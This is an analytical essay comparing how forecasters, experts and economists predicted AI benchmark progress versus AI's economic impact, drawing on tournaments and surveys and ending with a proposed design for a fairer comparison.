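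| Category | What the questions asked about | Forecasts were |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmarks | Best results on published machine-learning tests | Late |
| Computing power | Graphics chips' performance per dollar, total power of the world's top 500 supercomputers | Early |
| Publications | Number of new papers in a branch of machine learning by a given date | Early |
| Economic indicators | Market value of certain technology companies, the IT sector's weight in the S&P 500 share index | Slightly early, but consistent with no bias |

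The analyst used a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test to check whether all 69 percentiles together were evenly spread. The departure from an even spread was small enough to be chance, but pooling can hide errors in opposite directions. If 23 benchmark questions averaged 0.7 and the 46 others averaged 0.4, all 69 together would average 0.5, the same as evenly spread percentiles.

The analyst also calculated a 95% confidence interval for each category's average percentile. The interval for benchmarks didn't overlap with those for computing power or publications, and it overlapped with the one for economic indicators by only two percentage points. The analyst then used a regression to estimate how far the other three averages fell below the benchmark average. All three gaps had p-values under 0.01, meaning chance alone would produce gaps that large less than 1% of the time.

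For economic indicators, the intervals overlap but the gap is still significant. This can happen because, when two averages are equally precise, 95% intervals that only just touch already correspond to a p-value of about 0.006. The tests therefore support the claim that the crowd was later on benchmarks than on economic indicators. The familiar pattern also requires the crowd to be early on economic indicators, which the tests don't show. Both tests treat the questions as independent, which related benchmarks are not, so the true p-values are probably higher.

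The analyst had doubts about the other categories too. Most of the top 500 supercomputers run scientific simulations and contribute little to AI, and some of the fastest have no graphics chips. Over six months, the number of new papers may depend more on conference deadlines than on growth in the field. Neither category really measures impact, because chips are an input to AI research and papers are an output, and both could double without changing anyone's job. The economic indicators come closer to measuring impact, but a technology company's market value also depends on interest rates and on businesses unrelated to AI.

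The results are also limited because most of the 69 questions came due before or soon after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, when few companies outside the technology industry had started to use generative AI. The crowd's forecasts of share prices in 2021 are weak evidence of how well it would have predicted AI's effect on work.

The tournament's forecasts were also not very good. Their average log score was 0.70, where zero is the score for treating every value in the allowed range as equally likely. The average for all numerical questions on Metaculus was 2.17. Alexander's essay on AI forecasting, *Through a Glass Darkly*, cites a similar but smaller gap on yes-or-no questions, where Metaculus beat a simple baseline by 0.88 on AI and 1.25 on all subjects. AI questions may be harder, or they may attract weaker forecasters.

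When the tournament's forecasts were too high, they were usually far too high. Results fell below the forecasts' 10th percentile more often than between the 10th and the 50th. If the crowd had been calibrated, results would have fallen between the 10th and the 50th four times as often as below the 10th. The largest surprises included computing power and economic indicators as well as text and image tests, and the analyst saw no common cause. Forecasts with longer horizons were no worse.

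The forecasters were also only roughly the same for both kinds of question. Between 25 and 100 people answered each question under the same rules, but nobody had to answer them all, so people who follow the chip industry may have answered the chip questions and left the language tests to others. An earlier set of Metaculus questions, from late 2019 and early 2020, went to a mix of the site's top forecasters and AI safety experts. They scored 1.77 on the numerical questions and showed no overall bias, but only 34 questions had resolved, too few to divide by type.

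### Test scores against climate technology

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament comes closer to comparing the same people on both kinds of question. Hadshar's *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs* reports that 80 superforecasters and 89 experts took part between June and October 2022. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) rounds the total to 170, split evenly between the two groups. Participants first forecast alone, then in teams made up only of superforecasters or only of experts, then in mixed teams that debated the answers and forecast again. The organisers promised prizes for accuracy on the questions about 2024 and 2030.

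The 89 experts included specialists in risks other than AI and people who study threats to humanity in general. In its later scoring, the Forecasting Research Institute counted experts as *domain experts* on a question only if it covered their own field, so the domain experts on AI are a small part of the 89.

By mid-2025 the institute could settle 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. Four of those 38 were about how well AI would do on tests. The table gives the probability each group assigned to the result that occurred. It also gives an approximate outcome percentile, assuming the probability covers any result at least that good.

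| Result | Superforecasters' probability | Outcome percentile | Domain experts' probability | Outcome percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 0.91 | 21.4% | 0.79 |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 0.93 | 25.0% | 0.75 |
| QuALITY score (questions on long texts) | 20.1% | 0.80 | 43.5% | 0.57 |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, July 2025 | 2.3% | 0.98 | 8.6% | 0.91 |
| Average | 9.7% | 0.90 | 24.6% | 0.75 |

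Both groups expected slower progress than occurred on all four benchmarks, and the superforecasters were further off. The domain experts' error on QuALITY was trivial, since the actual result fell at 0.57 in their forecast distribution, close to the middle. The four results are related, as they were in Hypermind's contest.

Forecasters in the same tournament also predicted progress in climate technology, where they made the opposite error and expected too much. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median domain expert $3.50. Machines that take carbon dioxide directly out of the air captured 0.01 million tonnes in 2024, while the superforecasters had expected 0.32 million tonnes and the domain experts 0.60 million.

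The superforecasters give us nearly the comparison we want. The same group, with the same prizes, predicted that progress on AI tests would come later than it did and that progress on climate equipment would come sooner than it did, so they weren't simply cautious about technology. The domain experts don't allow this comparison, because those who know about hydrogen are mostly different people from those who know about language models.

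In both fields, the domain experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters did, which made them less wrong about AI and more wrong about climate. This looks like a population effect, in which specialists have more faith in their own technology than generalists do. The experts' advantage on AI and disadvantage on climate may partly cancel in an overall score, which could help explain why the institute found the two groups about equally accurate across the 38 questions.

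But the difference between the groups doesn't explain the direction of the errors. The groups' median forecasts for the price of hydrogen were a dollar apart, and the more accurate one was still three dollars too low. Replacing one group with the other would have changed the size of each error, but it wouldn't have turned a late forecast into an early one.

Climate technology is an imperfect stand-in for AI's impact. A hydrogen plant needs land, permits, cheap power and customers, and can take years to build. Some effects of AI also depend on buildings and regulators, as robotaxis do, but a company can give software to thousands of employees in a week. The result therefore supports the general idea that forecasters overestimate how quickly people build and install things, but it doesn't show whether they make the same error about AI in offices.

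The tournament also asked questions about AI that didn't involve test scores, including how much the largest AI experiment would spend on computing by the end of 2024. Hadshar gives a median forecast of $35 million for the superforecasters and $60 million for all 89 experts, not only those in AI. A similar Metaculus question, *Most expensive AI training run by year*, has a first result of 178. If that means $178 million by 2024, the superforecasters were too low by a factor of about five and the experts by a factor of about three.

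In their written arguments, several teams noted that the largest training runs had cost around $10 million for a few years and assumed that this would continue. One pointed out that spending had already fallen far behind an older trend, under which the largest run of 2021 would have cost between $200 million and $1.5 billion. Others expected companies to cut costs after the easy money of earlier years, or thought that developers would run out of text to train on. A minority expected competition among rich companies to push spending much higher. The superforecasters' forecasts for 2024 to 2050 implied spending growth of about 6% to 11% a year, while the research group Epoch AI estimated 34% to 91% by extending past trends.

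Spending on training is neither a test score nor an effect on the wider world, but it is measured in dollars and depends on managers and investors. Forecasts of it were late, while the Metaculus crowd's forecasts of computing power were early. Whether a question concerns a published test therefore doesn't by itself explain why some forecasts are late and others early.

The same tournament also includes true impact questions that have not yet resolved, such as the share of people in rich countries who will be in the labour force and the share of US output from software and information services, both in 2030. Once these resolve, the institute can compare the same people's errors on AI tests and on AI's economic effects. The comparison will be imperfect because participants forecast the test results two or three years ahead and the economic outcomes eight years ahead.

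That difference in horizon could matter a great deal. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, found that the participants most worried about AI gave unusually extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the next few years. They favour the explanation that people look for evidence that supports their views, and do so more freely when their forecasts won't soon be tested. If so, the same person could forecast next year's test scores more carefully than the economy in 2050. A study that compares short-term benchmark questions with long-term impact questions would then mistake an effect of horizon for an effect of subject.

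A reader commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* noted that 51% of the experts dropped out during the tournament, compared with 19% of the superforecasters, and suggested that the experts who stayed were unusually open to unorthodox beliefs. Another reader quoted the institute's finding that 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. These differences weaken any comparison between the two groups, but they matter less when comparing the superforecasters' own forecasts across the two kinds of question.

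### Test scores against revenue and public concern

The website AI Digest ran a survey, later analysed by Epoch AI, that asked the same people five benchmark questions and two clear impact questions. The 421 participants forecast where AI would stand at the end of 2025. Most came from AI Digest's newsletter and its posts on X. About three-quarters had some professional or academic experience in AI, usually five years or less. Half expected machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030, and three-quarters gave more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to something as bad as human extinction.

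The errors were more mixed in direction than they should have been if temperament decided it, because a group like this would then have forecast almost everything too early. The last column shows how many of the respondents' 80% ranges contained the actual result.

| Question | Value when asked | Median forecast | Result | Ranges that held the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning engineering) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 87% |
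| SWE-bench Verified (programming) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% | 87% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 70% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 86% |
| FrontierMath (hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% | 77% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 58% |
| Americans who name computers or technology as the top problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% | 73% |

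Respondents' forecasts were close on RE-Bench and FrontierMath, but they underestimated progress on Cybench and OSWorld and overestimated it on SWE-bench Verified. RE-Bench scores the AI's starting code as 0 and a strong human solution as 1, so a score can exceed 1.

The respondents' ranges were about right for benchmarks, where on average 81% contained the result. For revenue, 58% did, so many respondents were far too confident. Only about 110 to 150 people gave usable ranges for each question. Epoch AI raised the OSWorld result from 66.3% to 72.6% after publishing its analysis, so the 86% figure may be out of date.

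The forecasters' accuracy on FrontierMath was partly luck. Before OpenAI announced o3's score, the median forecast was about 30% below the eventual result, and afterwards it was about 10% above. The overall median was almost exactly right because the earlier and later errors offset each other.

AI Digest told respondents that the three companies had annualised revenue of $4.7 billion, but the OpenAI part of that figure dated from August 2024, and the total was about $6.4 billion by the end of the year. The median forecast of $16 billion implies that revenue would grow to 3.4 times its starting value. The same growth from $6.4 billion gives about $22 billion, so the old figure accounts for about two-fifths of the miss. The rest came from revenue growing faster than forecast, to about 4.8 times its starting value in a single year.

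Some respondents may have thought the question was about total revenue during 2025, which would be much lower. Epoch AI checked the 33 written explanations and found that nine clearly referred to annualised revenue, two clearly referred to the full year, and the rest were too vague to classify.

The respondents overestimated public concern. They expected the share of Americans who name technology as the country's biggest problem to grow about fivefold, but it grew by about half. Some of the highest forecasts came from people who thought that job losses and safety worries would draw the public's attention. Epoch AI suspects that many others just chose a round number. The forecast was 3.2 times the result, a proportionally larger error than the underestimate of revenue, which came in at 1.9 times the forecast.

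The choice between revenue and public concern changes the verdict on the familiar pattern.

| What counts as impact | Forecasts of impact were | Does this fit the familiar pattern? |
|---|---|---|
| Public concern only | Early | Yes |
| Revenue only | Very late | No, they were later on impact than on most tests |
| Both | One late, one early | No clear direction |

There are decent arguments for and against counting revenue as impact. People seldom keep paying for something useless, which favours counting it. Epoch AI's writer largely agrees that models get impressive faster than they get useful, but treats revenue as a possible counterexample because it grew faster than even enthusiasts expected. But revenue measures what sellers receive, not what buyers gain. A firm can pay for AI tools and see no change in output, as most of the executives surveyed in *Firm Data on AI* reported. Both questions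 are impact questions by the definition used here, but two questions can't settle the matter, and the verdict shouldn't depend on a category chosen after the results are in.

In the survey's remaining questions, which fit neither category, respondents estimated the chance that OpenAI would raise its own ratings of how dangerous its models were in four areas. OpenAI dropped one area, persuasion, and raised its ratings in the other three. The median forecasts for those were 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for models acting autonomously, and 30% for chemical, biological and nuclear risks. Their average Brier penalty was 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 for answering 50% every time. The 30% forecast accounted for most of the penalty. Many respondents doubted that AI could help invent a new kind of threat, and overlooked that the rating would also rise if AI could help people with basic training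 make a known one.

The survey also allows a small test of the population effect. Respondents who expected human-level machines by 2030 gave higher forecasts on FrontierMath than those who expected them later. But the two groups were about equally accurate across the five tests. The average score was −0.014 for the 2030 group and +0.059 for the later group, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

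Ajeya Cotra came third out of the 421, and graded her own forecasts on Planned Obsolescence. She had overestimated progress on every benchmark except FrontierMath, which she had forecast a week before the o3 announcement. She had predicted about $17 billion in revenue, a little over half the actual figure. She noted that, according to conventional wisdom, forecasters make the opposite errors, and she felt she had made them herself in earlier years, although she hadn't written down clear predictions then.

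Her forecasts for the end of 2026 are already turning out differently. She expected a FrontierMath score of about 80%, which models had passed by September. Her median for the same three companies' combined revenue was $110 billion, with a 20th percentile of $60 billion and an 80th of $300 billion. OpenAI and Anthropic had nearly reached that median by July without xAI, so the total will probably pass it but should stay inside her range. She called $110 billion a fivefold rise, but it is 3.6 times the 2025 figure. A fivefold rise would have put her median at about $150 billion.

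So one careful forecaster predicted test results too early and revenue too late in 2025, and will probably be too late on both in 2026. AI Digest's survey for 2026 can't be scored until the year ends. If one person's errors can change direction in a year, a study of one year's questions can't establish a stable difference between types of question, even if the same people answer both types.

### All tasks or all occupations

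Comparing tournament forecasts on different subjects works only if everything else stays the same. The researcher Katja Grace used a cleaner method in her 2016 survey of 352 people who had published at leading AI conferences. The survey asked about the same future event in two ways and randomly assigned each respondent to one wording. Random assignment makes the two groups alike on average, so a large gap between their answers has to come from the wording.

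One version of the question was about when unaided machines would be able to "accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". The other followed a series of questions about particular jobs and was about when all occupations would be fully automatable, meaning that for any occupation, machines could be built to do the work better and more cheaply than people. Alexander reports median dates of 2061 for all tasks and 2138 for all occupations.

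These dates are inconsistent. An occupation is made up of tasks, so machines that can do every task can do every occupation. The second date should therefore be no later than the first, but it was 77 years later. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports a later round with 2,778 researchers, in which the median dates were 2047 and 2116, still 69 years apart. The experts and superforecasters on the LEAP panel differed by only three years on when AGI would arrive. Although the panel used another definition, the wording of the question changed the date much more than the choice of forecasters did.

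Alexander's explanation is that most respondents had no settled view and made one up on the spot. Many of them worked on narrow problems such as recognising images, and had never thought carefully about when machines would do everything. He compares them with the respondents to a 2010 poll, in which more Americans supported letting "gays" serve in the military than supported letting "homosexuals" serve. The list of particular jobs may also have affected the answers, since someone who has just thought about a surgeon or a shop assistant can more easily imagine what a machine might fail to do.

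Other forecasts are just as sensitive to how the question is asked. The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed the public alongside its 2022 tournament, and according to a reader of the results, people's estimates of the risk of human extinction were about a million times lower when they answered in odds (one in some number) than in percentages. One of the institute's employees, writing in a personal capacity, thought the effect would be weaker among experts and superforecasters, but nobody had tested them. The format can matter for ordinary questions too. When Grace asked respondents for the year by which AI had a 50% chance of reaching an image-recognition milestone, they answered 2020. When she gave others the year 2026 and asked for the probability, they also answered 50%. If AI had reached the milestone in 2023, the first forecast would have been too early and the second too late.

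The same surveys asked about 32 narrower milestones, such as folding laundry or writing a school essay, and people disagree about how accurate the 2016 answers were. When Alexander graded them in 2023, he counted six milestones that had arrived sooner than the median forecast and six that had arrived later or were overdue. Only one fell outside the experts' 90% range, which was beating the best human players of the video game Angry Birds. The experts had been sure AI would do that by then. They had forecast the school essay for 2023, the same year Alexander judged that AI could write one.

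Grace's second survey, in the summer of 2022, makes the first survey's result look more like luck. It put the same questions to 740 researchers, only 45 of whom had answered in 2016. Nine milestones arrived sooner than this group's median forecasts and none arrived later. Eight of the nine fell outside the 90% range. Some had already happened before the survey. Respondents expected AI to be good enough to win the World Series of Poker in 2027, although a program had beaten a former champion in 2019. Three months after the survey, ChatGPT reached five more milestones that the researchers had expected to take between four and ten years.

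Alexander suspects that people pick a number of years that sounds sensible and add it to the current year. Someone who always says "six years" will be wrong in the second survey if the event happens six years after the first. This habit alone would have moved the forecast dates by six years between the surveys, while a fixed view of the future would not have moved them. The median milestone moved by three years. The researchers were also poor at predicting the order in which AI would achieve the tasks, with a correlation of only 0.1 to 0.2 between the expected and actual order.

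Since Alexander's grading, the 2016 survey's record has shifted towards forecasting events too late. Its respondents expected AI to prove theorems worthy of the top mathematics journals in 2066, and the 2022 respondents expected it in 2037. The solutions to the Navier–Stokes problem and the Riemann hypothesis in 2026 surely meet that standard, so the first forecast was 40 years too late and the second 11. Nobody could have known this in 2023. A forecast for 2066 can turn out to be too late at any time before then, but it can't be judged too early until 2066 has passed, so a balanced score for a list of long-dated forecasts is only provisional.

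The milestones concern what AI can do, so they belong on the capability side, along with most of the famous public claims. The question about occupations is also about capability, although it sounds like one about impact, because it covers only whether machines "could be built", not whether any employer would buy them. Respondents gave it much later dates than the milestones, but an expectation that companies will adopt AI slowly would explain the gap only if they were answering a question about adoption that Grace's survey didn't include.

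## Separating beliefs about capability from beliefs about impact

Grace asked researchers whether machines could do every job, but not whether employers would buy them. A forecast of AI's impact has to cover both, so it is a *joint forecast*, which combines a belief about how capable AI will become with a belief about what will follow from that. The second belief is a *conditional forecast*, a forecast of one thing on the assumption that another has happened.

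Suppose three people forecast yearly economic growth, and all expect 2% if AI progress is not rapid.

| Forecaster | Chance of rapid AI progress | Growth if it happens | Overall forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 10% | 7% | 2.5% |
| Ben | 50% | 3% | 2.5% |
| Carla | 50% | 10% | 6% |

Ben's overall forecast is 0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × 2 = 2.5%, and the others are calculated the same way. Ben and Carla agree about AI progress and would probably forecast similar benchmark scores, but their growth forecasts differ by 3.5 percentage points. Ana and Ben give the same growth forecast, Ana because she doubts that rapid progress will happen and Ben because he doubts that it would raise growth much.

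If rapid progress happens and growth is 3%, Ana's and Ben's growth forecasts will both be off by half a percentage point. But Ana will have underestimated AI progress and overestimated its effect on growth, and the two errors will have mostly cancelled. This is the familiar pattern of errors within one person, and nobody could detect it from her growth forecast alone.

### Three scenarios for 2030

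To measure the two beliefs separately, Karger and colleagues surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI experts, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the US public between October 2025 and February 2026. The AI experts were 27 employees of AI companies and 25 policy researchers. The survey took eight hours on average. The researchers paid participants for their time and gave prizes for the best written reasoning, but did not reward accuracy.

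Everyone read three descriptions of what AI might be able to do by the end of 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is an assistant that can handle about half of the freelance programming jobs that take a person a day. In the moderate one, it can handle almost all such jobs that take up to five days, and robotaxis can drive anywhere a person can. In the rapid one, AI surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks, and autonomous researchers finish years of work in months or days. AI has to match a person's cost and reliability for a capability to count, even if nobody uses it.

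Respondents gave the probability that each scenario would be the one a panel of experts in 2030 most often chose as the best match. This wording avoids the confusion in LEAP between a probability and a share of votes.

| Average probability | Slow | Moderate | Rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 39% | 47% | 14% |
| AI experts | 38% | 46% | 16% |
| Superforecasters | 45% | 42% | 13% |
| Public | 41% | 41% | 18% |

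They then forecast the economy twice, first based on everything they believed about AI, and then assuming each scenario in turn. The next table gives each group's median overall forecast and its median forecast for the rapid scenario. Labour-force participation, the share of people aged 16 or over who have a job or are looking for one, was 62.6% in January 2025.

| Group | Yearly growth, 2025–2029 | Yearly growth, 2045–2049 | Participation, 2030 | Participation, 2050 |
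|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5%, rapid 3.3% | 2.5%, rapid 3.5% | 61.0%, rapid 59.1% | 58.3%, rapid 55.0% |
| AI experts | 2.5%, rapid 3.7% | 3.0%, rapid 5.3% | 61.1%, rapid 60.0% | 60.0%, rapid 54.0% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5%, rapid 3.7% | 2.5%, rapid 4.0% | 62.0%, rapid 59.0% | 58.2%, rapid 54.6% |
| Public | 2.4%, rapid 3.5% | 2.8%, rapid 4.5% | 62.0%, rapid 60.6% | 60.0%, rapid 57.7% |

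Growth had averaged 2.4% over the previous five years, so most people expected capable AI and an ordinary economy. The economists' forecasts were consistent with each other. Their median forecasts for growth to 2030 were 2.0% if AI progress was slow, 2.6% if it was moderate and 3.3% if it was rapid. Weighting these by the average probability of each scenario gives 2.47%, close to their overall forecast of 2.5%. An economist with these views who became certain of rapid progress would therefore raise their growth forecast by less than one percentage point.

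In their written reasons, the economists most often said that useful technologies spread slowly and unevenly. They pointed to electricity, cars and personal computers, which took decades to show up in productivity. They also mentioned ageing populations, trade wars, and shortages of energy and chips. According to the summary by Karger and colleagues, the fifth of respondents with the highest growth forecasts tended to expect scientific breakthroughs large enough to outweigh these obstacles.

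Factors unrelated to AI, mainly ageing, account for much of the participation forecasts. To isolate AI's effect, the researchers compared economists' forecasts for 2050 under two scenarios, which were 59.2% participation after slow AI progress and 55.0% after rapid progress. The difference of 4.2 percentage points is about 11 million people at today's population, which the researchers round to 10 million lost jobs. This estimate assumes that AI displaces hardly anyone in the slow scenario, and the researchers warn that the scenarios could differ in other ways.

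### Splitting the variance

Karger and colleagues then asked whether people disagree about the economy because they disagree about AI. They pooled the economists' forecasts into one distribution and used the *law of total variance* to divide its spread into parts. If Y is growth and S is the scenario, the law is

Var(Y) = E[Var(Y | S)] + Var(E[Y | S]).

The first term is the average variance within scenarios, and the second is the variance of the scenarios' average outcomes. Each term can be split again into the uncertainty of individual forecasters and the disagreement between them.

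Suppose an optimist gives rapid progress a 75% chance, and expects growth of 5% if it happens and 1% if it doesn't. Suppose a sceptic gives it a 25% chance and expects 3% growth either way. Both have a standard deviation of 0.5 percentage points around their expected growth in each case.

1. The average chance of rapid progress is 50%. The optimist supplies three-quarters of that probability, so the pooled growth forecast for the rapid scenario is 0.75 × 5 + 0.25 × 3 = 4.5%. Without rapid progress the weights swap, and the forecast is 0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 3 = 2.5%.
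2. Both averages are one point from the overall mean of 3.5%, so the variance between scenarios is 1² = 1.
3. Each person's probability is 0.25 away from the average of 0.5, and the scenarios are two points apart. Disagreement about the pace of AI therefore contributes 0.25² × 2² = 0.25. The other 0.75 comes from each person's own doubt about which scenario will happen.
4. Inside each scenario, the two people are two points apart, with weights of 0.75 and 0.25. Disagreement about AI's effects contributes 0.75 × 0.25 × 2² = 0.75.
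5. Each person's own doubt about the effects adds 0.5² = 0.25, which brings the total to 2.

Survey respondents gave a 10th, 50th and 90th percentile only for their overall forecast and for the rapid scenario, so the researchers fitted a distribution to each and used them to deduce a single distribution for slow and moderate progress combined. For example, someone who expects 2.5% overall and 3.3% under rapid progress, which they give a 14% chance, must expect about 2.4% if progress is slow or moderate. The researchers dropped people whose answers implied an impossible distribution, including over a third of the public on growth to 2030.

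| Source of variance | Example | Economists, growth to 2030 | Economists, participation in 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each forecaster's doubt about AI's effects | 12.5% | 78.7% | 56.7% |
| Disagreement about AI's effects | 37.5% | 16.1% | 39.7% |
| Each forecaster's doubt about the pace of AI | 37.5% | 4.9% | 3.5% |
| Disagreement about the pace of AI | 12.5% | 0.3% | 0.2% |

Most of the variance comes from individual economists being very unsure about growth within any scenario, not from disagreement between them. About 98% of the disagreement about growth to 2030 (16.1 out of 16.4) concerned AI's effects. The other groups showed the same pattern.

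Differences between groups were also small compared with differences within them. The four groups' median forecasts for growth to 2030 were within 0.1 points of each other, while the middle half of the economists ranged from 2.0% to 3.0%. The clearest exception is growth in the late 2040s after rapid progress, where the AI experts' median was 1.8 points above the economists'. Even there, the middle half of the AI experts ranged from 3.1% to 10%, a range much wider than the gap between the two medians.

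### Cunningham's case for capability

Karger and colleagues present their result as a reply to the economist Tom Cunningham, whom they quote as writing that "The disagreement is about the AI, not about the economics." In Cunningham's view, people broadly agree on what very capable AI would do but disagree about whether it is coming.

Published growth models support this view. Cunningham (2025), in *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth*, lists the assumptions behind 12 of them. Daron Acemoglu assumed that AI could affect 20% of US work tasks and that firms would profitably automate 23% of those within ten years, or 4.6% of all tasks. He concluded that productivity would rise by at most 0.71% over the decade. Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh assumed that AI would be able to do every task within 20 years, and their model gave growth of about 18% a year. Both models treat the economy as a collection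 of tasks, but their assumptions about AI are very different.

Other writers divide the dispute differently. AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* compares the same two forecasts and traces the gap between them to three questions, the first being which jobs AI can automate. Carnegie Endowment (2026) treats the pace of AI progress and the barriers to adoption as a single dispute, so it leaves open how much each contributes to the disagreement.

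The survey results give reason to doubt that Cunningham's explanation fits the respondents. Economists who gave rapid progress an above-median chance forecast 2.6% growth to 2030, while the rest forecast 2.2%, and the two groups' forecasts overlapped a lot. When LEAP used a shorter version of the survey in February 2026, the median economist gave rapid progress a 20% chance instead of 10%, yet still forecast 2.5% growth. Different people took part, so this isn't a clean experiment, but doubling the chance of rapid progress would have changed the growth forecast more if beliefs about AI progress drove it.

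The economists' forecasts also differ from the high-growth models on what capable AI would do. In one such model, built by Epoch AI, growth reaches 12% a year once AI has automated 40% of economic tasks. The median economist expects 3.3% in a scenario where AI could do most tasks better than people. The conditions differ because the model's threshold is based on tasks AI has taken over, while the scenario is based on tasks it could take over. But how fast firms adopt a capable technology is a question about the economy, and Cunningham says there is little disagreement about the economy.

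However, the 0.3% share for the pace of AI is weaker evidence than it looks. As step 3 of the example shows, that component is the variance in people's probabilities multiplied by the squared gap in expected growth between scenarios. The middle half of the economists' probabilities for rapid progress ran from 6.7% to 20%, which suggests a standard deviation of about ten points. They expected growth to differ by only about one point between the rapid scenario and the others. Disagreement about pace therefore contributes roughly 0.1² × 1² = 0.01, out of a total variance of 2.2.

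Suppose the same economists kept their probabilities but all accepted Korinek and Suh's 18% growth for the rapid scenario. The gap would be about 15.6 points, and disagreement about pace would contribute 0.1² × 15.6² = 2.4, more than six times the 0.36 that disagreement about effects contributes now. Cunningham could therefore be right about people who expect advanced AI to transform the economy, while Karger and colleagues are right about economists who mostly don't.

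The method also counts some disagreement about capability as disagreement about effects, because two people who imagine the rapid scenario may picture AI with different abilities. Karger and colleagues acknowledge this but think it matters little, because respondents who departed from the descriptions mostly did so in the same way, by assuming faster progress in mental tasks and slower progress in robotics.

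Combining the slow and moderate scenarios causes a similar problem, since it puts people who disagree about which of the two is coming in the same category. The economists expected growth to differ by 0.6 points between the two scenarios, and their probabilities for slow progress had a standard deviation of roughly 32 points. That disagreement contributes about 0.32² × 0.6² = 0.04 to the variance, or under 2% of the total. Counting it as disagreement about capability rather than impact would not change the conclusion for 2030.

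The result for 2050 is less secure. The scenarios describe AI at the end of 2030 but not over the next 20 years, so two economists who assume the same scenario can still expect very different AI by 2050. Those differing expectations could account for some of the 39.7% on participation.

The survey's design may have narrowed both kinds of disagreement. Before respondents gave their probabilities, they saw the average answers from an earlier expert panel, including 47.9% for moderate progress. The economists then gave it 47.4% on average. The forecasting page also displayed past growth prominently, and Karger and colleagues suggest that respondents may have kept their forecasts too close to it.

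### Company leaders and the unresolved forecasts

These results are evidence against a simple population effect among the groups surveyed. If AI employees were optimistic and economists cautious about everything, their probabilities and growth forecasts for 2030 should have differed clearly, but they hardly did. Switching from one economist to another would usually change the forecast more than switching from economists to AI experts.

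The people who made the best-known early claims weren't in the survey. The researchers recruited research and engineering staff from AI companies but did not recruit company leaders as a separate group. Only about 3% of invited experts finished the survey, and those who spent eight hours on it may not be typical of their professions.

Amodei warned of 10% to 20% unemployment within five years. In the conditional forecasts, the median economist expected 6% unemployment in 2030 even after rapid AI progress. Most of these economists would therefore not come close to Amodei's warning even if they accepted his view of the technology. Part of the difference may come from the definition of unemployment, because people who stop looking for work leave the labour force and no longer count as unemployed.

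Some economists have since signed a more dramatic public statement, reported by Fortune (2026), warning that AI may become radically more powerful within ten years and could transform the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did. The statement covers both halves of the joint forecast, but "may" and "could" are compatible with almost any probability, including the 14% that the surveyed economists gave to rapid progress. The signatories are also self-selected, so the statement is poor evidence that the typical economist has changed position.

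Nobody can yet say which group forecasts impact best, or whether the economists were late or early. Groups can agree and all be wrong, as the LEAP panel's forecasts for FrontierMath showed. The main forecasts run to 2030 and 2050, and growth by then will also depend on recessions, wars and immigration. Karger and colleagues plan to compare the groups' accuracy as results arrive. But only one of the three scenarios can best match what happens, so nobody will be able to score the forecasts for the other two.

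The survey included five short-term questions that can be checked sooner, including US growth over 2026 and the annualised revenue of the largest AI company at the end of December 2026. The revenue question will show whether these groups were late on one kind of impact, but it can't test their views on jobs or growth decades from now.

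## How to design and analyse a fair comparison

Nobody seems to have asked company leaders and tournament forecasters the same benchmark and impact questions with the same rewards. A research team could do this with a few hundred participants and about 50 questions over several years.

### Writing and matching the questions

The team first makes two lists. One contains every published AI test that meets a fixed standard, such as having a public leaderboard with at least four past results. The other contains every regularly published statistic on AI revenue, adoption, productivity effects, jobs and public concern. Two people who will have no part in the analysis check each entry against the definitions of benchmark and impact questions, and the team publishes their decisions before anyone makes a forecast.

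The team then draws tests at random and pairs each one with a similar impact question that has the same horizon and resolution date. If everyone answers in the same week, questions with the same horizon also resolve at about the same time. But a team that pools several years of forecasts could pair a test score for 2023 with a jobs figure for 2028, and the effect of a recession between those dates would look like a difference between types of question.

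The paired questions also need a similar amount of past data. Epoch AI suggests that respondents to AI Digest's survey did worse on real-world effects partly because they had less good data to extrapolate from. If every benchmark question comes with ten past results and every impact question with two, part of any difference in errors will come from the amount of data.

Finally, the two questions should be equally far from a simple trend. To check this, the team extends each series with the same method and measures that method's usual error over the same horizon. An invented pair might look like this.

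| | Benchmark question | Impact question |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Best score on a programming test, end of 2028 | Share of US firms using AI, end of 2028 |
| Latest value | 40% | 16% |
| Value if the trend continues | 60% | 24% |
| Typical error of the trend over two years | 10 points | 4 points |
| Threshold for a yes-or-no version | 70% | 28% |

In both cases, the trend implies a rise of two typical errors, and the threshold is one typical error above the trend. Without this matching, a team might ask whether a test score will reach its trend value and whether unemployment will double, then conclude that people are bad at forecasting impact.

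Numerical questions are better than yes-or-no questions here because an outcome percentile needs a whole distribution. The team can also treat the trend in past scores as an extra forecaster. If the trend's distribution for the test is a bell curve centred on 60 with a standard deviation of 10, and the actual score is 75, the trend's outcome percentile is 0.93. A group that also gets 0.93 underestimated progress no more than the trend did, while a group that gets 0.99 did worse than the trend despite having the past scores.

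### Recruiting people and collecting forecasts

The comparison should include tournament forecasters with measured track records, company leaders, industry staff, software sellers and commentators. Leaders won't spend eight hours on a survey, so the team has to give each person only some of the questions.

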